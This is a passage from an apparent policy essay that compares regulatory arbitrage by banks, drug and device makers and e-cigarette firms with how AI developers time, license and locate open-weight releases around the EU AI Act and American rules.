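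An effect test covers more but meets more resistance. Thirteen global banks formed a coalition against the CFTC's broad reading of its powers, and the five largest American banks met the agency more than 300 times between 2010 and 2013. SIFMA and other trade groups sued, and lost their challenge to the guidance in September 2014. The court treated the guidance as a non-binding policy statement, while recognising that firms would follow it to avoid trouble.

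Bank executives said that European trading platforms refused to deal with American banks for fear of coming under the CFTC's authority, and that some foreign clients threatened to use other banks. An AI developer whose licence excludes Europeans is making a choice similar to the platforms'. The 2020 rule was somewhat narrower, exempting some swaps between foreign parties even if staff in the United States had arranged them.

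### Why weights are easier to move than swaps

A swap can last for years, and the customer relies on the bank to pay throughout. One hedge fund lawyer told Levinson that the fund did not want to deal with a subsidiary without a guarantee. Banks overcame this objection because their affiliates were still large companies with famous owners, whereas a shell company with no money could not have sold many swaps.

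The same shell company could publish a model's weights. Once people have downloaded them, they no longer need the publisher, which could then close. Some business customers want support and updates, but they can buy these from another firm. A developer would therefore lose less by using a weak affiliate than a bank does.

Regulators also have more time to respond to swaps than to published weights, which no later rule can bring back. Swap contracts expire, banks write new ones, and the business continues only while the affiliate stays open, so a better rule can bring much of it back.

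Hosted AI services resemble swaps much more than published weights do, because the provider must keep serving customers it usually knows something about. Beylin notes that financial services pass between identifiable parties, whereas pollution can harm people who had no part in the deal. Published weights are more like pollution in that respect.

Beylin also argues that a country could protect itself without matching foreign rules by stopping losses from flowing back from foreign subsidiaries to their American parents. Several agencies would have to cooperate and keep the barrier in place during a crisis. No similar barrier would work for released weights, because anyone with a copy could cause harm without involving the parent company.

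The parent company matters most before publication, when someone has to pay for the training. If a rule applies only to the company that publishes, a developer could train a model in California, transfer the weights to a foreign subsidiary and have it release them, much as banks signed swaps in London. If the rule also covers the company that trained the model or paid for the training, it still applies after the transfer. Such a rule would not cover an independent foreign developer unless that developer did business in the country that wrote the rule.

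## Medicines, devices and e-cigarettes: choosing the first market and beating the start date

Just as banks could choose the country in which they signed a swap, companies that make medicines and medical devices often choose which regulator examines a product first, because they usually need permission before they can sell it. Norway began licensing medicines in 1928 and the United States in the 1930s (Feick, *Regulatory Europeanization, National Autonomy and Regulatory Effectiveness*, 2002). Regulators therefore have decades of experience with approval rules, and researchers can compare what happened to products that took different routes.

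### Choosing the lead country inside Europe

Most European countries had no effective control over new medicines until 1961, when it became clear that the sedative thalidomide had caused severe deformities in thousands of babies. The European Economic Community issued its first common rules in 1965, hoping that its members would accept each other's approvals. They seldom did, because national officials judged the same evidence differently. In 1995 the EU introduced two new procedures.

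Under the mutual recognition procedure, a company picks one country, the "reference member state", to assess its medicine. If that country approves it, the company asks others to accept the decision. They can refuse only over "serious concerns" about public health. If one does, officials meet to resolve the disagreement. If they fail, the European institutions can make a ruling that binds every country where the company has applied.

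National agencies competed for the role of reference country because the work brought them fees. Britain's agency promoted its speed, and the French agency opened a small office in London. Approval times in most of the larger countries had already moved closer together in the early 1990s, and Feick suggests that competition between agencies was a cause.

A company could also avoid a sceptical country by withdrawing its application there and keeping its approvals elsewhere. Between 1995 and 2001, companies began 1,676 mutual recognition procedures. Officials held 284 meetings to settle disagreements, but only 10 cases went to a binding ruling. In 2000, companies withdrew from at least one country in 30.5% of completed procedures. A company was usually better off losing one market than waiting for a ruling that might go against it everywhere.

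Most of these withdrawals do not look like attempts to sell dangerous drugs. The national agencies examined six months of cases from 2000 and found that France accounted for almost half of the withdrawals, and that almost half involved generic drugs, which are copies of established medicines. More than half arose from disagreements over the product summary, the official description of what a medicine is for and how to use it. Some national regulators feared that competition for clients would weaken safety standards, but nobody had systematic data on whether decisions had become worse.

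The centralised procedure, also new in 1995, took away the choice of country. The EU made it compulsory for medicines developed with biotechnology and optional for other innovative ones. A company files a single application, a committee of experts from all the national agencies assesses it, and the European Commission issues one decision for the whole EU. A company that withdraws its application can try again only through the same procedure.

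Companies liked the centralised procedure even though it gave them less choice. In a survey that Feick cites, 29 of 32 companies were satisfied with it, compared with 23 of 52 for mutual recognition. One approval opened every national market, and the median decision took about 1.2 years, four or five months less than mutual recognition. Companies still avoided formal refusals by withdrawing applications. They withdrew 60 of the 335 filed by the end of 2001, while the committee gave only eight negative opinions.

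Companies can still choose the lead country for other medicines. The European Commission's *Authorisation procedures* says that most conventional medicines go through mutual recognition, and that companies can also apply to several countries at once, with one acting as the reference. Under *Placing on the Market* (2007), a title of the EU's medicines directive, the company must submit the same dossier in each country and ask one of them to take the lead. A company can therefore choose which regulator applies the rules, but the rules are largely the same everywhere. In *EU Pharma Legislation Review Series*, Bogaert (2023) noted that the Commission's proposed reform would keep both procedures. RAPS's *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026) reports that the reformed legislation enters into force on December 23, 2026.

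### Why device makers launched in Europe first

Device makers had a wider choice, because European and American rules required different evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must find a high-risk device both safe and effective, which generally takes randomised trials with thousands of patients and costs tens of millions of dollars. Under the EU's 1993 directive, a maker had to show only that the device was safe and performed as intended, and simpler trials were usually enough. Private organisations called notified bodies made the decision. There were more than 70 of them, and a maker could choose any that covered its type of device. Approval from one allowed the maker to sell the device throughout the EU.

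Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared how the two systems work for coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold open the heart's arteries. They used monthly records from 2004 to 2013 for 372 American hospitals and 416 in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom.

| Coronary stents, 2004–2013 | European countries | United States |
|---|---|---|
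| Average number of products on sale at one time | 39 | 11 |
| Products with a published trial before launch | 20% | 86% |
| Typical number of patients in those trials | 280 | 1,313 |
| Typical total length of those trials | 19 months | 28 months |

Many device makers are American, but they typically launched in Europe well before the FDA approved their products. Stents that reached both markets arrived in the United States 10 months later on average, and 17 months later if they released a drug into the artery. In *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014) examined 27 other heart devices with European certificates and found longer gaps, of three to seven years. Only seven of the 27 also had American approval.

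Differences in regulation seem to explain much of the delay. TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* reports that the median gap between European and American approval was one month when a maker only had to show American regulators that its device was much like one already on sale, and 36.3 months when the device needed a full new approval. Devices that need full approval are also more novel, which could account for some of the difference.

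These companies chose their regulator by selling first in Europe while keeping their laboratories in America. An AI developer could similarly stay at home and release a model first in a country with lighter rules. American patients had to wait for the stents, but the model's weights would reach users everywhere at once.

### Safety alerts for devices approved first in Europe

Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, tested whether devices that reached Europe first had more safety problems. They identified 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices approved in Europe between 2005 and 2010, then searched for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016.

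Regulators or makers had issued alerts or recalls for 62 of the 232 devices approved first in the EU (27%), compared with 11 of the 77 approved first in the United States (14%). After Hwang and colleagues adjusted for device type, approval route, company size and other factors, devices approved first in the EU had alerts or recalls at 2.9 times the rate of those approved first in the United States (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

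The comparison does not show that weaker review caused the additional alerts. European review may have let through worse devices, or makers may have sent their riskier devices to Europe first. Of the 232 devices in the EU-first group, 103 had no American approval, and their makers may have kept some of them out of the United States because they expected the FDA to refuse them. Either explanation would concern a regulator, and the second matters for AI because developers with doubtful models could avoid review in the same way. Alerts also vary in seriousness, so a higher rate does not necessarily mean more injuries.

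Other comparisons gave conflicting answers. Grennan and Town describe a series of reports by the Boston Consulting Group that found no difference in recalls for devices sold in both markets. The FDA responded by citing 12 devices approved in Europe but not in the United States. Four had seriously harmed patients, and the other eight would not have met the FDA's standard for effectiveness. The FDA chose those cases to make its argument, so they show that harm occurred but not how often.

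Secrecy makes the question hard to settle. Hwang and colleagues found published results of the main trials for only 37 of the 75 devices they classed as major innovations. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* reports that Heneghan and colleagues sought information on 192 devices that had been the subject of British safety alerts, but only four manufacturers supplied it. The *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* found very little evidence on European approvals, because the data are not public.

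### What extra testing was worth for coronary stents

Grennan and Town estimated what patients gained from America's longer trials and what they lost by waiting. European hospitals could buy some stents that were still in trials for the FDA and others that were not. The stents in American trials were better on average when they arrived in Europe, but doctors were about equally uncertain about both groups.

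Over the following months, European doctors' use of the stents being tested in trials increased and became steadier, while their use of other stents did not change in this way. Grennan and Town concluded that doctors were learning from the trials, because ordinary use of a stent seemed to teach them almost nothing. No European system linked the stents that hospitals implanted to patients' later outcomes.

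They then built a model to estimate how much longer European trials should have been. They measured the benefit as consumer surplus, the value of the stents to patients beyond their price.

| Estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| Best length of extra testing in Europe | 16 to 17 months |
| Gain in consumer surplus from that testing | 5.2% to 6.7% |
| Gain after counting makers' profits and trial costs | 3.9% to 6.3% |
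| Loss to Europe if the United States dropped its extra testing | 6.4% of total surplus |

The ranges depend on whether costly trials only delay stents or also deter makers from launching them. American requirements were statistically indistinguishable from the best policy in the model. Europe also benefited from trials it did not require, and when Grennan and Town counted this benefit, the consumer gain from stricter European rules fell to between 2.0% and 3.1%.

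Earlier access also had benefits. In an average month, 49% of the stents that European doctors used were not yet on sale in the United States. Consumer surplus in Europe rose by 10% over the decade, mainly because doctors had a wider range of stents, including products for unusual cases. Trials much longer than the best length would have done patients more harm than good by delaying new stents. The best length was shorter when existing treatments were worse, because patients had more to gain from a new product.

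In Grennan and Town's model, better monitoring could make early approval more attractive. In the extreme case where doctors learned as much after approval as they did from trials, at no additional cost, total welfare would rise by 15% to 18%. A similar trade-off could apply to hosted AI models, which developers can monitor, but hardly to published weights.

The study is a limited guide to AI because both markets required basic safety tests, so it shows the value of additional evidence on effectiveness, not the value of having any safety review. Its calculation also leaves out harm to people other than the buyer, which is minor for stents but not for AI.

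### Renewing device certificates before the new EU rules

In 2017 the EU adopted the Medical Device Regulation, which required more clinical evidence for high-risk devices. It was due to apply from May 26, 2020, but lawmakers postponed it for a year because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Certificates that notified bodies issued under the old rules before the start date stayed valid for their normal term of up to five years or until late May 2024, whichever came first.

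This gave makers a reason to renew early. A company whose certificate would expire in early 2022 could renew it in early 2021 and gain about two more years before it had to meet the new requirements. The company could not significantly change the device's design or purpose during that time. The EU's AI Act similarly gave older models until 2027 to comply, but developers did not need a certificate before the cut-off.

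In 2022 notified bodies counted 22,793 old certificates that would expire between that year and May 2024. Of these, 17,095 (75%) would expire in the first five months of 2024. If makers had renewed five-year certificates at a steady rate, the share would have been a little over half. The difference suggests that many companies renewed early, but the count does not show why they renewed, and certificates for new products could explain some of it.

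The bunching also created a problem for regulators. By October 2022, notified bodies had issued only about 2,000 certificates under the new rules, and officials feared that hospitals would lose devices they needed. In March 2023 lawmakers extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for high-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others, provided that makers had applied for new certificates by May 2024 and met other conditions. A maker that renewed in early 2021 could therefore get almost seven extra years in all. Regulators may find it hard to end a grace period on time when many products depend on it.

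### E-cigarettes on sale by August 8, 2016

The American e-cigarette rule gave companies much less notice. FDA published *Deeming Tobacco Products to Be Subject to the Federal Food, Drug* (2016) on May 10, and it took effect on August 8. It extended the approval requirement for cigarettes to e-cigarettes, cigars and several other products.

The rule treated products differently according to when they first went on sale:

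- **By February 15, 2007:** no approval needed. Hardly any e-cigarettes qualified.
- **After that date but before August 8, 2016:** the maker could keep selling the product while it prepared an application and the FDA considered it.
- **From August 8, 2016:** the maker needed approval before selling the product.

According to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Final Deeming Regulations Covers all "Tobacco Products"*, makers in the middle group had between one and two years to apply, depending on the type of application. Fortune's *Why E-Cigarette Makers Just Launched a Flood of New Products* (2016) put the total period, including the FDA's review, at up to three years. The extra time was a temporary delay in enforcement. In Convenience Store News' *FDA's Deeming Rule Goes Into Effect* (2016), the president of the American Vaping Association, an industry group, called it a countdown to a ban on 99.9% of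 vapour products.

Company officials and industry experts told Fortune that makers launched large numbers of new products in the three months before the cut-off. Mistic E-Cigs had planned to release a new vaporiser later that year, and its staff worked 14-hour days to finish it in time. The president of the cigar company J.C. Newman said it had tried to do in 90 days what usually took three years. Many companies met the deadline with only limited shipments or prototypes.

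Among the large companies, Reynolds American, which made the best-selling e-cigarette, introduced nothing new that summer, while Altria launched new flavours. The approval process threatened small firms most, because many could not afford it. Some small firms also launched products while the industry was trying to delay the rule through lawsuits and legislation.

Several executives openly said they had acted early because of the rule, an admission that is rare among executives and that AI developers have seldom made. But Fortune didn't report how many products were launched or how many would be launched in a normal summer, and the people it quoted worked in or with the industry. The evidence is enough to conclude that companies rushed, but not to estimate how many additional products resulted.

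Later counts do not fill that gap. The FDA postponed the application deadline to 2022, but a federal court brought it forward to 2020. By September 2020, companies had applied for approval of more than 6.5 million products, because every combination of flavour, strength and bottle size needed its own application. One company submitted about 4.5 million of these applications. By then, products that reached the shops in the summer of 2016 had been on sale for four years without approval.

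Juul, the most important product to benefit from the extra time, went on sale in 2015, before the rush. It came to dominate the American market, and the share of high-school students who vaped rose from about 11% in 2016 to about 28% in 2019. A start-date exemption can therefore do more harm through products already on sale than through those that companies hurried out.

The small shipments in 2016 also show why a rule must define what counts as being on the market. If an early version of an AI model can secure extra time for later versions, as the European Commission's guidelines may allow, the early version only needs to exist before the deadline.

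### When the patient travels to the treatment

Patients can also get around an approval rule by obtaining a drug abroad. The FDA never approved thalidomide as a sedative, but the drug harmed some American babies whose mothers had taken it while travelling or obtained it from Canadian pharmacies. The American company preparing to sell it had also given samples to doctors.

Some clinics in countries with looser rules now build their business on such travel, offering gene or cell therapies that no major regulator has approved. In 2015 Elizabeth Parrish, the head of the American company BioViva, announced that she had received an experimental gene therapy in Colombia. Another American company, Minicircle, has offered a muscle-building gene therapy for about $25,000 in Próspera, a zone in Honduras with its own business rules.

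Price and travel limit the number of customers for a treatment, and most of the risk falls on the person who chooses it. Neither price nor travel limits the use of published weights in this way, and the risk isn't mostly confined to the people who choose to use them.

### Recall, seizure and refused payment

Regulators of physical products have several ways to act after a product reaches the market, though none works perfectly.

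| Measure | Medicines, devices and e-cigarettes | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Removes stock from shops and hospitals, but implants usually stay in patients | Removes the publisher's copy only |
| Seizure | Stops shipments at the border or in warehouses | Few physical goods to seize |
| Refused payment | Hospitals and insurers decline to buy | No sale to block, though some businesses may avoid the model |
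| End of production | Supply runs out | Users can keep making copies |

In the EU, a member state can recall even a centrally approved medicine from its own market to protect public health until the European institutions make a final decision. Governments have also applied stricter standards to medicines already on sale. This was one of the main reasons the number of branded medicines fell, by Feick's estimate, from about 15,000 in the late 1970s to 6,700 in 2001 in Britain, and from 7,800 to 2,100 in France. In 2001, Germany was still re-examining medicines that companies had registered before 1978.

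Seizure works less well when a product is cheap and many companies make it. In December 2023, American officials announced that they had seized about 1.4 million unauthorised e-cigarettes at Los Angeles airport. This stopped anyone from using those e-cigarettes, but shops across the country were still selling similar products.

Payers can weaken the incentive to launch early by refusing to pay, without any change in the law. Austrian officials assess new hospital treatments before deciding whether to pay for them, and Wild and colleagues used those assessments because the evidence behind the European certificates was secret. Doctors can have a similar effect. Hwang told TCTMD that European clinicians seemed to be waiting for American trial results before recommending new devices, so makers sold little in the meantime. A developer that gives its weights away has no sales of them to lose.

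## What AI developers have done so far

In the summer of 2016, e-cigarette executives told reporters that they were hurrying to beat a deadline. No AI developer is known to have said the same about publishing weights, so the evidence comes mostly from release dates, licences and the reasons companies gave for other decisions. The best evidence is a company's statement that a rule changed its plans. Suggestive timing, such as a release just before a deadline, is weaker evidence. Much of the record is consistent with avoiding review but doesn't show it, because the company would probably have done the same without the rule.

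### Releases around August 2, 2025

The EU's cut-off is the best available test of whether developers rush releases to beat a start date. If developers valued the two extra years it gave older models, an unusual number of releases should fall in late July. These were the main releases in the four weeks before and after the cut-off.

| Date (2025) | Model | Developer | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 9 | Grok 4 | xAI | Closed |
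| July 11 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | Open |
| July 21 | Qwen3-235B, updated | Alibaba | Open |
| July 22 | Qwen3-Coder | Alibaba | Open |
| July 28 | GLM-4.5 | Z.AI | Open |
| August 1 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Google | Closed |
| August 5 | gpt-oss | OpenAI | Open |
| August 5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | Closed |
| August 7 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | Closed |
| August 21 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek | Open |
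| August 23 | Grok 2.5 | xAI | Open |

Of the seven open releases, four came before the date and three after it. But three of the seven were older models in a new form. Alibaba's July 21 release was a retrained version of a model from April, DeepSeek-V3.1 extended one from December 2024, and xAI had offered Grok 2.5 as a hosted service in 2024. Under the Commission's guidelines, these three could probably have kept an older date no matter when the new versions came out.

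Of the four new open models, Kimi K2, Qwen3-Coder and GLM-4.5 were released before the date and gpt-oss was released after it. This is weak evidence of a rush, because if each model had been equally likely to come out before or after the date, at least three would have come out before it about 31% of the time. A longer list that included smaller models might also give a different count.

The July release dates of the three early models are at most suggestive of an attempt to avoid the Act. All three models came from Chinese companies, which had other reasons to publish that month. They compete directly with one another, and Shanghai held China's main AI conference from July 26 to 28. Their later conduct also makes it unlikely that they were thinking of European law, since a company that ignores a duty has no need to avoid it by publishing early. The Act requires a public summary of the training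 data for models released after the cut-off, but in August 2026, researchers at the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin could find only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, that had published one.

On July 11, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed an open-weight model that the company had planned to release the following week, before the cut-off. He said that OpenAI needed more time for safety tests, and pointed out that nobody can take weights back once they are released. A mid-July release would have qualified for the extra time that gpt-oss missed by three days.

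This is good evidence that the extra time did not determine OpenAI's schedule. The company might still respond to a costlier rule, since the Act's duties carried no fines for their first year.

### The date when fines began

Developers seem to have paid much more attention to August 2, 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine them. The training-data summaries are a rough measure of this because they are public and often dated.

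In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (December 2025), Open Future complained that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had all released models without an adequate training data summary since the duty to publish one began, although all three had promised one by signing the EU's code of practice. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (March 2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reviewed the five summaries they had found. Four came from smaller or open-source developers and met the Act's standard, but Microsoft's did not. They found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

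The number of public summaries of training content rose quickly once fines were possible. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 on August 7, and by early December AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80, along with 46 models that seemed to need a summary but had none. One of the 39 was OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026). It is dated July 30, 2026, three days before the fines began and more than seven months after OpenAI placed the model on the European market on December 11, 2025.

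Open Future suggested in December 2025 that companies were buying time until someone else published first, and that they might be reluctant to reveal that they all train on nearly the same public data. Blankvoort and colleagues presumed that companies were exploiting the gap between the duty and its enforcement. These are critics' inferences, not statements by the companies. AIAL also found the documents so hard to locate that some may have existed before anyone counted them. Still, OpenAI's date seems to support the critics' inferences.

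The companies delayed paperwork instead of rushing to release models, and they could do so because the duty took effect a year before the penalties. This supports one part of the earlier calculation, that the burden of a rule depends on whether developers expect enforcement. A start date should cause little rushing if it carries no penalties. Penalties could cause more, but only if earlier releases are exempt, and the August 2026 date did not exempt models released in the previous year.

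Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on July 27, 2026, six days before fines under the EU AI Act began. The date is consistent with a wish to avoid the Act but is little evidence of one, because Moonshot had been free to publish at any time, had announced the schedule on July 16, and gained no exemption in Europe by finishing before August.

Researchers may soon know more about smaller publishers. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examines how the AI Act affects Hugging Face, where most open developers post their models, and centers its data collection on August 2, 2026.

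### A new release with an old date

A developer can also benefit from a cut-off by arguing that a new release counts as an old model, since the Commission's guidelines treat everything built from one large pre-training run as a single model.

GPT-5 is a possible example. In January 2026, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that the Commission was still assessing whether the duties applied immediately to newer models. AIAL's tracker lists GPT-5 neither among the models with summaries nor among those without. By contrast, OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.2 describes that model as "not a modification or a fine-tune" of an earlier one. OpenAI might regard GPT-5 as a continuation of an older model, or AIAL's list might be incomplete, and the documents do not show which.

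This method is easier for a developer than rushing, because the developer can finish the model first and argue afterwards about whether it derives from an earlier one. It is harder to use for a company's first open model. Open models also need a summary, and AIAL lists gpt-oss among those without one, 16 months after its release.

### December releases before January deadlines

New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois audit law take effect on January 1, 2027, so any rush to release models before then would appear in December 2026. That month has just begun, and releases in earlier Decembers show that normal seasonal activity could easily look like a rush.

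| December | Law starting on January 1 | Open releases | Closed releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | None comparable | Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3 | OpenAI's o1, Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| 2025 | California's SB 53 | DeepSeek-V3.2, Mistral Large 3, Nemotron 3 Nano | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash |
| 2026 | New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 | Too early to count | Too early to count |

The cluster of releases in December 2025 is weak evidence that developers were rushing to get ahead of the California law. The previous December was also busy, with no such law approaching. Developers like to finish projects before the end of the year and respond to each other's launches. The open models released in December 2025 were also probably too small to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations, in which case the law gave their developers no reason to hurry.

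To detect a rush to release weights before January 2027, researchers would need to compare December 2026 with earlier Decembers and look only at developers that the laws cover. Covered companies that publish weights include Google, OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia. A single strong open model from one of them in late December would be weak evidence of a rush, since these laws only require disclosure and audits. The evidence would be stronger if the company published a model without its usual hosted launch, or well before the date it had announced.

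### Responses to the American exemption

The August 2026 framework reportedly exempts open-weight models from federal review, so it might have encouraged an American company to publish weights it would otherwise have kept private. No company is known to have said that this happened. The timing of events doesn't suggest it either, since no closed developer switched to open release soon after the August 4 meeting, for example.

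The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, a policy paper by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, appeared on October 23, eleven weeks after the meeting. It still described American open releases as voluntary, one-off events, and said that the leading laboratories did not publish even their older models. One reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to copy a stronger one's answers. A rival with the weights could collect as many answers as it liked without the original developer being able to detect or limit it. The paper proposes exempting the laboratories from some antitrust liability in return for regular open releases, which suggests that the August exemption was not enough of an incentive.

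The exemption could probably have influenced only a few companies. Ramkumar's sources expected the review to cover mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Like the imaginary Alder, these companies would lose too much income by switching to open weights. Companies for which the choice was closer, such as Meta, might not have faced review anyway.

Secrecy weakened the incentive further, because the companies most likely to use the exemption knew the least about its terms. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), more than 25 organisations from the left and the right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the text.

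Developers may still respond. Four months is a short time to change a business plan, and a company that doubted the exemption would last had little reason to rely on it. The absence of a switch is evidence that the framework had no large, immediate effect, but it does not show what a clear and permanent exemption from a mandatory review would do.

### Commercial motives that came first

American companies that publish weights had given other reasons for doing so long before the framework existed. In a July 2024 defence of Meta's open Llama models, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta did not want to depend on a competitor's closed system, as it had depended on Apple's rules for mobile apps, and that selling access to models was not Meta's business. A company that doesn't sell access to its models gives up little by publishing them, with or without an exemption.

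OpenAI's reasons were more defensive. On January 20, 2025, China's DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and very capable open model. Later that month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" over open release, and in March the company said it would publish an open-weight model. It released that model, gpt-oss, about ten months before the executive order that led to the American review.

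Nvidia, which profits from open models by selling chips, was already publishing its Nemotron models in 2025. The exemption suits Nvidia well, but the company had reason to publish without it.

These companies' open releases are compatible with a wish to avoid review but do not prove it. Their stated motives are also self-serving, because a company that wanted to avoid regulators could easily cite competition or customer choice. The dates are more useful, because a reason that a company gave and acted on in 2024 cannot be a response to a rule that officials wrote in 2026.

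The July 2026 open letter might still have influenced the exemption. Companies that already profited from open weights had an interest in persuading the government to leave them alone, and they said so publicly eleven days before the August meeting. If they helped bring about the exemption, their business models shaped the rule more than the rule shaped releases. Economists studying the exemption's effects would have to account for this, since the number of open releases would be high both before and after it.

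### Chinese open releases

Chinese laboratories publish many of the strongest open models, and a voluntary American scheme would not cover them, whatever its terms. According to Axios, American officials have considered an advisory against using Chinese models, but this would only discourage users, not prevent a release.

Moonshot and its Chinese rivals would presumably publish weights from home even if the United States did not review models, because they have strong commercial reasons to do so. The Manhattan Institute paper attributes the success of Chinese models largely to price. Any company with servers can run the published weights and sell access, so competition pushes the price close to the cost of computing. The developer gives up most of the income from selling access but gains users abroad, including American businesses that would not send their data to a service in China.

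DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave a further reason in a 2024 interview. He said that secrecy gives a company only a temporary advantage in a fast-moving technology, and that open release helps it win respect and attract talented staff. He did not cite avoiding regulators as a reason.

The effect on a national review is still serious. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, as UK AISI estimated for hacking skill, a 30-day review of an American model would take up about a seventh to a quarter of the time before a comparable open model appeared. The Manhattan Institute paper adds that independent testing found Chinese models far easier than American ones to trick into ignoring their safeguards, so the later open model may also be easier to misuse.

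European rules have had slightly more influence on Chinese developers. Eight of the 80 training-data summaries that AIAL had found by early December came from Chinese companies: four from ByteDance, two from MiniMax, and one each from DeepSeek and Tencent. In August, MiniMax was the only Chinese company whose summaries it had found. The new summaries are not very informative, and AIAL gave DeepSeek's a D+, but a company that intended to ignore European law completely would not have written one.

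The tracker has no entry for Kimi or Qwen, even among the missing summaries, so it does not show whether Moonshot and Alibaba have complied. In August, AIAL cited Kimi K3 as a reason for the Commission's AI Office to take an interest in Chinese providers.

American companies also release modified Chinese models under their own names. Microsoft retrained DeepSeek's R1 and released the result as MAI-DS-R1, and AIAL lists a European summary for it. American and European officials can easily reach the retrained model's publisher, though the original model remains available.

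### Moving training, headquarters or the publisher

Some AI companies have moved part of their work abroad because of export controls rather than model review. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in data centres in Southeast Asia to get access to Nvidia chips, which American export controls kept out of China. This regulatory arbitrage shows that a developer can train a model outside the country where it has its offices, which a rule based on the location of training would have to account for.

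The company behind Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks for its users, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. American limits on investment in Chinese AI and the company's wish for foreign customers explain the move better than any release rule. Manus also relied on other companies' models, so the company had no leading model of its own to publish. The move did not put it beyond the Chinese government's reach, since China's Ministry of Commerce began reviewing whether the deal complied with Chinese export rules when Meta agreed to buy the company.

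No leading American developer is known to have moved its headquarters or research abroad to avoid review. OpenAI and its partners are building a very large data centre in Abu Dhabi, but cheap energy and local investment are enough to explain that choice, and the company remains subject to American law. The project is therefore at most weak evidence of avoidance.

Using an affiliate has so far brought one large developer closer to a regulator. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.2 names OpenAI Ireland Ltd, a Dublin company, as the model's provider. Because that company is in the EU, it does not need a representative there, and the Commission can deal with a local company. Convenience is again a likely reason, since OpenAI already served European customers through Dublin. But a group that wanted to avoid the Act would hardly make an EU affiliate legally responsible for its models.

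### Models that companies kept out of Europe

Developers have stated their motives most clearly when withholding models, which is almost the opposite of rushing to release them. In July 2024, Meta announced that it would not release its new multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* reports that the company blamed unpredictable regulators and still planned to offer a text-only version. Meta did release the multimodal models in the UK, which has its own version of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. The company suggested that its problem was with how long European regulators took to interpret the law, not with the law itself.

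Meta then wrote the exclusion into its licences. Starting with Llama 3.2 in September 2024, people living in the EU and companies based there had no right to use the multimodal models. All the Llama 4 models released in April 2025 were multimodal, so the clause covered all of them. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* lists the release among several that reached Europe late or not at all.

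The licence allowed Europeans to use products that contained the models. Under the Commission's later guidelines, a developer avoids responsibility for such products only if it clearly excludes them too. A company trying to escape the AI Act would therefore have wanted a stricter clause. Meta's wording is more consistent with its stated concern about data protection.

Tencent's clause was stricter. The licence for its Hunyuan-Large model, published in November 2024, excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea, and barred people from using even the model's output there. All three places have demanding data protection rules, which are a more likely reason than the AI Act. The Act cannot fully explain the exclusions, because Britain has no comparable law. Tencent was later among the companies with a European training-data summary, for its Hy3 model, which suggests that it no longer keeps all its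 models out of Europe.

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI policy research centre GovAI, used public sources to find out which of 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026 reached Europe late or not at all. In the EU, 11% (about 41 models) were delayed or missing, compared with 7% (about 26) in the UK (Figueiredo, 2026). Both figures are relative to release in the United States (Markeviciute, 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*).

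Data protection law caused most of the delays that GovAI attributed to regulation. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any, though it warned that enforcement might change this. Its data end in May 2026, before the Commission could impose fines, and cover no Chinese developers.

Companies' explanations for these delays are also open to doubt. CEPA, a research organisation that studies transatlantic policy, reported that many European policymakers suspected American companies of holding back products to make a political point about the rules, while the companies insisted they were being prudent. A company could have both motives. Companies' stated motives are the best kind of evidence here, but a company that wants weaker rules has a reason to blame the rules for its delays.

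Users could copy Meta's files from public sites and repost them without the licence conditions, so the models could still reach Europeans. Excluding a region is the most visible form of jurisdiction shopping by open-weight developers, and it burdens them very little.

### Weights withheld or delayed for safety

Some developers have held weights back although nobody required it. The clearest case is OpenAI, which delayed its open-weight model in July 2025 to run safety tests. OpenAI may instead have delayed it because it wasn't ready. The company can't have worried much that the model would overshadow GPT-5, since it released the two within three days of each other.

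Meta also became more cautious, with Zuckerberg writing on July 30, 2025 that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that the company would have to be careful about which models it published. It had already released the last of its Llama models that April. Zuckerberg cited safety, but Meta was also spending heavily to catch up with its rivals, and a company that has spent more on a model has more reason to keep it private.

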